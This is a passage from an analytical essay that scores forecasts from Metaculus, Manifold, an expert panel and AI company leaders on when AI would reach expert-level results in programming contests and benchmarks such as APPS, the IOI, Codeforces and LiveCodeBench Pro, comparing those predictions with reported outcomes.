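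APPS had almost nothing to do with this outcome. When Besiroglu conceded, the best competition-level score on the full test set was about 15 percent. The takers needed only two of the seven achievements, so they could win without APPS. This made the bet much less vulnerable to an abandoned benchmark than a question that depends on APPS alone.

Users of Manifold, a play-money prediction market, kept betting on what would have happened under the original terms. In September 2024, traders in *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines by 2030?* put Barnett and Besiroglu's chance of winning at 1.9 percent. In February 2025, traders in *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines by 2026?* put their chance at 8 percent for the earlier deadline.

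### APPS in the question on general AI

A far more popular Metaculus question also has an APPS condition. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) had 1,741 forecasters by August 2025, more than twelve times as many as the question on competition problems. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* copies its criteria. A single AI system must be able to do all of the following:

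- hold a two-hour conversation by text, image and sound without the human judges identifying it as a machine, even though they ask questions meant to expose it
- assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car, given a suitable robot body and written instructions
- average at least 90 percent on MMLU, with at least 75 percent on every task
- solve at least 90 percent of the interview-level problems in APPS on the first try, by strict accuracy

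Interview problems are easier than competition problems, but the threshold is higher, at 90 percent. The two agent systems built on GPT-4o scored 80.4 and 77.5 percent on their small samples. The threshold may again be harder to reach than it looks, because a correct program can fail a faulty test, and 90 percent leaves little room for such failures.

The median for this question also moved later during 2025, from 4 April 2030 in the February copy of the Metaculus page to July 2032 in the August copy. According to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, which stores copies of the page, the median was April 2033 by 26 February 2026 and September 2032 by 15 March. A two-year delay among so many forecasters is further evidence that the smaller drift in the APPS question was part of a wider change. APPS probably caused little of this delay, since the robot condition looks harder to meet.

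This question can resolve even if scores are missing. It can resolve if a system demonstrates all four abilities, if its developers credibly state that it could, or by a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses. The developers or the committee could reasonably infer from results on harder contests that a system would pass the APPS condition, without anyone running the benchmark.

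The criteria have also changed before. The question opened in August 2020, nine months before APPS existed, so someone must have added the APPS condition later. By February 2026, the MMLU condition required only the 90 percent average, with no minimum for each task, while a condition on first-try strict accuracy remained. Metaculus could also replace APPS with a newer benchmark. That would make the question easier to resolve, but forecasts made under the old wording would then be about a slightly different event.

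## Forecasts of expert-level contest performance

Forecasts about contests should be easier to check than forecasts about APPS, because contests take place on fixed dates and publish their standings, while APPS forecasts can stay unresolved for years if nobody runs the benchmark. People can still disagree about what counts as winning a medal, and in one case the definition changes the answer by about half a year.

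### A gold medal at the IOI

The Metaculus question *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* opened on 13 September 2022, seven months after DeepMind announced AlphaCode. To meet the criteria, an AI must earn the equivalent of a gold medal on the most recent International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) test. About the top 8 percent of contestants get gold. The AI must follow the contestants' rules on time, submissions and internet access, and the tasks must not be in its training data, but it can use unlimited computing power.

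| Forecast | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy, question still open | 26 March 2025 | 25 February 2026 | 4 October 2027 | 40 |
| Final | 1 March 2025 | 28 November 2025 | 17 December 2026 | 42 |

Metaculus resolved the question to 3 February 2025, almost ten months before the final median forecast and a little before the lower quartile. The date almost certainly comes from OpenAI's paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, which reported o3's gold-level score on the IOI 2024 tasks. OpenAI must have run that test before publishing the paper, so o3 probably reached the score somewhat earlier.

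The test fits most of the criteria. IOI 2024 was still the latest IOI, o3 stayed within the submission limit, and OpenAI stated that the training data ended before the contest. The test is weakest on the requirement that the result be "reasonably verifiable", because OpenAI ran it itself, on a version of o3 that outsiders could not use.

A stricter reading would require a gold-level score during a live contest. OpenAI's systems fell short of a bronze medal at the IOI in 2024 and reached gold level in the summer of 2025. By that standard, the final median forecast was about four months late, and the actual date was well within the interquartile range. The median therefore looks much too late if a test after the contest counts, and nearly right otherwise.

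Before o3 existed, traders in the comments on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI*, which used the Metaculus resolution, disagreed about what counted as competing. One thought the AI would have to take part in the actual contest in September 2024. Others replied that "competes" could not mean this, because an AI isn't eligible to enter, and that someone could give it the 2024 tasks in December.

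The market's creator had also changed the rules earlier. The original rules required the AI to be published before the IOI took place, which would have excluded o3's score on the 2024 tasks. The creator replaced this requirement with a ban on training data from the contest and offered to compensate anyone who had already traded.

This market had 245 traders and a deadline of 1 January 2025. In 2023, its price implied about a 40 percent chance of a gold medal. A bot running GPT-4 called this slightly too low and recommended a small bet on YES. A human trader took GPT-4's poor Codeforces results as a "definite reason to update towards No". The price was below 10 percent in November and early December 2024. After OpenAI announced o3 that month, one trader who had bought YES expected some members of the public to get access in time to test it. None did, and the market resolved NO, 33 days before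 the date that Metaculus later chose.

A second Manifold market had the same rules, a deadline one year later and only 27 traders. It resolved YES on 18 April 2025. A commenter pointed to the o3 paper and said nobody on the site had noticed it for a month. The stricter reading would not have changed either market's outcome, since no AI system had won gold at a live IOI by the end of 2024 and one had by the end of 2025.

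### A Codeforces win in 2024

On Metaculus, RyanBeck asked whether an AI would win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024. The question was part of a prediction contest for that year and attracted 489 forecasters, more than ten times as many as the IOI question. The final community prediction was 0.8 percent, and the question resolved No on 5 January 2025.

A final forecast of 0.8 percent is not very impressive by itself, because by then the year was nearly over. The community's score gives a better idea of what people had expected earlier. For a yes-or-no question, Metaculus calculates the baseline score from the probability $p$ that forecasters gave to the actual outcome:

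$$100 \times (1 + \log_2 p)$$

A forecast of 50 percent scores 0, and complete certainty in the right answer scores 100. A copy of RyanBeck's question lists a community score of 89.8, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.93 for the right answer. The community therefore gave an AI win an average chance of at most about 7 percent while the question was being scored.

The 7 percent forecast was good, though one correct No can't show whether it was better than 2 or 15 percent. The first claimed wins in live rounds came in March 2026, when GrandCode's developers used unannounced accounts. An Nvidia model had already placed first in a simulated entry in the easiest division, so the date would be earlier if such entries counted. A similar question written now would need to specify the division and whether the AI has to enter openly.

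### A rating above the human record

OpenAI announced a Codeforces rating of 2727 for o3 in December 2024. Shortly afterward, the Manifold market *Will an AI model achieve superhuman ELO on Codeforces* let users bet on whether a laboratory would announce and verify a rating above 3985 by the end of 2025. That was the highest human rating at the time, according to the market's description.

| Date | Chance of a rating above 3985 | Traders |
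|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2025 | 69% | 3 |
| 31 January 2025 | 42% | 6 |
| 5 April 2025 | 68% | – |
| 12 July 2025 | 25% | 25 |

The January price of 69 percent came from three people betting play money, and one modest bet could have changed it substantially. In July, the market still had only 25 traders.

In a related Manifold market, *Top score on codeforces by an AI model*, 28 traders put a 69 percent chance on a top AI rating of 4000 or more at the end of 2025. About a week later, the probability was 72 percent. Any announcement from a reliable source counted, even for a model that was not public.

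Both markets appear to have been far too optimistic. The highest rating any laboratory is known to have reported by early 2026 is Google's 3455 for Gemini 3 Deep Think, 530 points short of 3985. Traders had given the range from 3250 to 3500 only an 8 percent chance. If no laboratory announced a higher rating before the deadline, the market on 3985 should have resolved NO.

The traders may have underestimated how much harder the top of the rating scale is. Under the Elo formula, a contestant rated 3985 is expected to solve about 94 percent of problems rated 3500. In OpenAI's tests, o3 had solved none of ten such problems.

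The threshold of 3985 was also a poor test of superhuman ability. By 2026 the best human on Codeforces was rated 3792, so a model could have outranked everyone on the site and still missed the threshold. A laboratory might also have been unable to report the required rating for a clearly superhuman model, because a model that wins every contest has no finite performance rating without a special convention.

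On 12 July 2025, four days before the AtCoder World Tour Finals, Manifold traders gave AI a 25 percent chance of beating the humans, according to a list of related questions on the site. OpenAI's system came second, behind Psyho. The phrase "beat humans" in the market's title is slightly ambiguous, since the system beat every other human, but it most naturally means that the AI had to win. The 25 percent forecast was reasonable because the AI came close to winning.

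### Markets that depend on rules as much as ability

Manifold's *When will AIs be good at solving complex problems?* takes bets on what percentage of Codeforces users will be rated below the best AI agent. In a copy from July 2025, when the market had 11 traders, the prices were 45 percent for the end of 2025, 59 percent for 2026 and 68 percent for 2027. These look far too low, since OpenAI had already placed o3 above 99.8 percent of contestants.

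The rules explain most of the gap. The agent must read the problems and submit its solutions to Codeforces without human help, using at most $80 of resources per contest. In June 2025, the market's creator added that a year would resolve to 0 percent if nobody could find a qualifying agent on the site. Codeforces' restrictions on AI make it hard for such an agent to keep an account. If any qualifying agent would outrank nearly all users, a market probability of 45 percent mostly reflects the chance that such an agent exists and that someone can find it.

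The other market, Manifold's *When will a single model first achieve 10@k solve rate >= 90%*, uses DeepMind's CodeContests problems and the 10@k measure from the AlphaCode paper, with no limit on k. Seven traders considered 2025 the most likely year, at 25 percent, and put 2026 at 18 percent. Solvita, the four-agent framework, reached 82.4 percent in 2026. If a team of agents scores above 90 percent, traders could still dispute whether it counts as "a single model".

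### What company leaders predicted

In a talk at the University of Tokyo in February 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's first reasoning model was around the millionth best competitive programmer in the world, a later one was in the top 10,000, and o3 was 175th. He said an internal model was already at about 50th place, and "maybe we'll hit number one by the end of this year".

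The gap between o3 and the best human looks smaller in ranks than in rating points. If the best human was rated 3985, the 174 places above o3 covered more than 1,250 points, about the same as the gap between a beginner rated 1450 and o3. Altman's remark may have helped raise the market's probability of a rating above 3985 from 42 percent at the end of January to 68 percent in April, but the market had so few traders that almost anything could have moved it.

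Altman's prediction is hard to score because he did not say which contest or ranking he meant. In 2025, OpenAI's system came first at the ICPC World Finals but not at AtCoder or the IOI, and OpenAI did not publish a Codeforces rating above the best human's. OpenAI won both AtCoder finals in July 2026. If Altman meant first place among the best individual contestants, his prediction was about seven months too early, though he had qualified it with "maybe".

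Kevin Weil, who joined OpenAI in 2024 as head of product, was asked in a YouTube interview about a forecast that AI would automate coding by 2027. According to OKdiario's *Kevin Weil, creador de ChatGPT*, he said he would be surprised if it took that long, but limited his answer to competitive programming benchmarks. The AtCoder results of July 2026 support this narrower forecast. The newspaper's headline instead attributes to him a prediction that AI will surpass "programmers" before the end of the year. It also calls him the creator of ChatGPT, which the article contradicts.

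### The expert panel and LiveCodeBench Pro

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys a fixed panel every month about the future of AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's experts as highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. The panel also includes some 1,400 members of the public and about 60 "superforecasters", who earned that label through very accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics.

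Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, FRI asked forecasters to predict the highest score any AI would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, which are rated above 3000 on Codeforces. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14 percent for 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on the hard problems from the third quarter of 2025, reaching the median expert forecast for 2030 about five years early.

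The forecast for 2026 is already too low. FRI counts the best score on any of the benchmark's problem sets, so the result will be at least 33 percent even if later sets are harder. FRI concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Panelists disagreed widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60 percent by 2030.

But the set had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader commented that when FRI asked the question, the four leading models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 added two problems that no model had solved before, a smaller advance than the rise from 7 to 33 percent suggests.

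Luck could explain part of the jump. If GPT-5.2 could solve only 14 percent of such problems in the long run, it would still have about a 5 percent chance of solving five or more out of 15. Because the question counts the best score, every additional model adds another chance of a lucky result. Among ten such models with independent results, at least one would solve five or more about 39 percent of the time. Models tend to succeed and fail on similar problems, which lowers this figure, but the best score on so few problems still tends to overstate ability.

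Other evidence still suggests that the experts' forecast of 14 percent was too low. If the hard problems have an average rating of 3200, a score of 14 percent corresponds to a Codeforces rating of about 2885. A contestant rated 3455, the rating Google later reported for Gemini 3 Deep Think, would solve about 81 percent of them. Even if Google's figure were several hundred points too high, the forecast would still have been too low.

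The panelists' caution was understandable. Every model had scored zero on the hard problems when the benchmark launched in June 2025, and the best had solved just one in 15 by November. Scores near zero make a sudden rise hard to predict, because a model that is close to solving the problems can score about the same as one that is far from solving them.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Some prices in the table come from markets with so few traders that they are closer to the opinions of individuals than to a crowd's forecast. The last column marks these prices as "thin".

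| Forecast | Forecasters | Probability or median | Outcome | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: first IOI gold | 42 | 28 November 2025 | 3 February 2025, or summer 2025 in a live contest | Too slow, or nearly right for a live contest |
| Manifold: IOI gold before 2025 | 245 | About 40% in 2023, under 10% in late 2024 | No | Right, by 33 days |
| RyanBeck: AI wins a Codeforces contest in 2024 | 489 | 0.8% at the end | No | Right |
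| Manifold: rating above 3985 by end of 2025 | 3 to 25 | 25% to 69% | No such rating known | Too fast for most of the year; thin; poor threshold |
| Manifold: top AI rating of 4000 or more at end of 2025 | 28 | 72% | No such rating known | Too fast; thin |
| Manifold: AI beats humans at AtCoder finals 2025 | – | 25% | AI came second | Reasonable |
| Altman: number one by end of 2025 | 1 | "Maybe" | First at the ICPC, second at AtCoder, sixth at the IOI | Badly specified |
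| Weil: ahead in competitive programming before 2027 | 1 | – | AI won both AtCoder finals in July 2026 | Right |
| FRI: LiveCodeBench Pro Hard in 2026 | Expert panel | 14% | At least 33% | Too slow; small problem set |
| Metaculus: over 80% on competition-level APPS | 141 | 26 May 2027 | Unresolved | Badly specified |
| Metaculus: best score on introductory APPS | 6 and 7 | 11.9% for 2022, 42.5% for 2023 | 7.08% and 54.5% | Too fast, then too slow; thin |
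| Barnett and Besiroglu: at most one of seven achievements by the deadline | 2 | Even odds for 2026 | Both conceded in 2023 | Too slow, by their own account |
| Metaculus: first general AI, with an APPS condition | 1,741 | September 2032 | Unresolved | Too early to judge |

Among forecasts whose outcomes are known, none from the larger groups clearly overestimated the pace of progress. The forecasts that clearly did came from markets with fewer than 30 traders, in the months after o3's rating made news.

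### From contests to software work

In the Manifold market "Benchmark Gap #3", users bet on whether "entry level" AI programmers would be in industry use less than two years after a model achieved superhuman performance on a competitive programming benchmark. The market probability was 73 percent in January 2025, according to Manifold, and 68 percent in another copy of uncertain date. A version that allowed five years stood at 92 percent in April 2025. Together, these figures imply roughly a 20 percent chance of a gap of two to five years and an 8 percent chance of a longer one.

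The forecast's two-year deadline depends on which result counts as superhuman performance. If the ICPC result is enough, the two years end in September 2027. If the AtCoder Algorithm finals were required, they end in July 2028. "Entry level" is even harder to define. A junior programmer reads unfamiliar code, asks what a vague request means and takes responsibility for a change after it goes live. A company could use AI to write most of the code in that job without having an AI programmer in this sense.

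OpenAI did not train its 2025 contest models specifically for the IOI or ICPC, so the general reasoning that helped them there could also help with ordinary code. OpenAI researcher Ahmed El-Kishky told eWeek in *How OpenAI Trained for Its Big Coding Victory* that contests are "not really an end goal" but a way to measure progress. The company did not plan to release the experimental model from the ICPC, though it might use the research behind it in other models.

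Altman was more cautious in his Tokyo talk, saying that using reinforcement learning to train models to reason improves them in certain areas rather than in everything. He also said that a lot of research remained before OpenAI would have a coding agent. Contests are among the areas best suited to this training because solutions are judged automatically.

SWE-bench Verified is closer to everyday programming than contests are. Its 500 tasks require the AI to change existing code to fix small problems that users reported in real Python projects. At the end of 2024, o3 raised the best score from 55.0 to 71.7 percent, according to Epoch AI, which analyzed a survey of 421 people who had forecast AI progress during 2025. o3 also brought a large jump in Codeforces ratings, so the two skills improved together in at least one important model. Scores on several other benchmarks in the survey also tend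 to rise together, perhaps because they all partly measure the same ability.

The median forecaster expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to reach 88 percent by the end of 2025. The actual best was 80.9 percent, only nine points higher than o3's. The forecasters, mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress, were therefore somewhat too optimistic about software repair, in the same year that OpenAI's system solved every problem at the ICPC World Finals. However, they underestimated scores on other benchmarks, such as one on cybersecurity.

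Even a very high score on such tests leaves much of a programmer's job untested. Epoch AI makes this point about RE-Bench, a set of machine learning tasks on which the best AI score for 2025 exceeded the human baseline. The RE-Bench tasks give clear feedback and involve little parallel work, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. OKdiario gives everyday examples of what contests leave out, such as last-minute changes to the requirements and an old server that fails when nobody is monitoring it.

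*COMPASS* (2025) argues that judging programs only by whether they pass tests ignores their efficiency and quality, and so overstates how ready models are for real use. It proposes a broader assessment using 50 problems from contests on Codility, a programming test site, with results from human participants for comparison. This can show whether a model writes clean and efficient solutions to contest problems, but not whether it could maintain a large program.

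At the 15 largest technology companies, people with at most one year of experience made up 15 percent of new hires in 2019 and 2023 but about 7 percent by the time of FRI's survey in late 2025. The median expert expected the share to stay near that level through 2040, and the median superforecaster expected it to recover to 10 percent. Some panelists thought companies would use AI and contractors in place of beginners, while others pointed to the wider economy. Most of the fall must have happened before any AI system had beaten the top humans in a major contest, so superhuman contest performance can't be its main cause, though weaker AI tools may have contributed.

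The 421 forecasters also greatly underestimated AI revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. This shows that customers found the models useful, although the revenue came from all uses, not just programming.

A direct test of transfer would compare two otherwise identical models, one trained on contest problems and one not, on the same software tasks. The evidence here only shows that contest and software skills improved in the same period, which could be because larger models and better training help with both.

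### Forecasts still open

These forecasts have deadlines at the end of 2026 or later, except where noted. Most of the prices are from 2025 and may have changed since.

- Metaculus on competition-level APPS problems, on the first general AI system, and on introductory APPS problems in 2024 and 2025 (closed to new forecasts but still unresolved in June 2026).
- FRI on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard: the final figure for 2026 will be at least 33 percent, and the forecast for the end of 2030 is also still open.
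- Manifold on whether AI will surpass all living humans in coding ability by January 2027: the price was 30 percent in April 2025.
- Manifold on the share of Codeforces users below the best cheap, fully automated agent: 59 percent for 2026 and 68 percent for 2027.
- Manifold on solving 90 percent of CodeContests with ten submissions per problem: the market closes in 2032.
- The two "Benchmark Gap" questions: counting from the ICPC result, the two-year version would run until September 2027 and the five-year version until September 2030.
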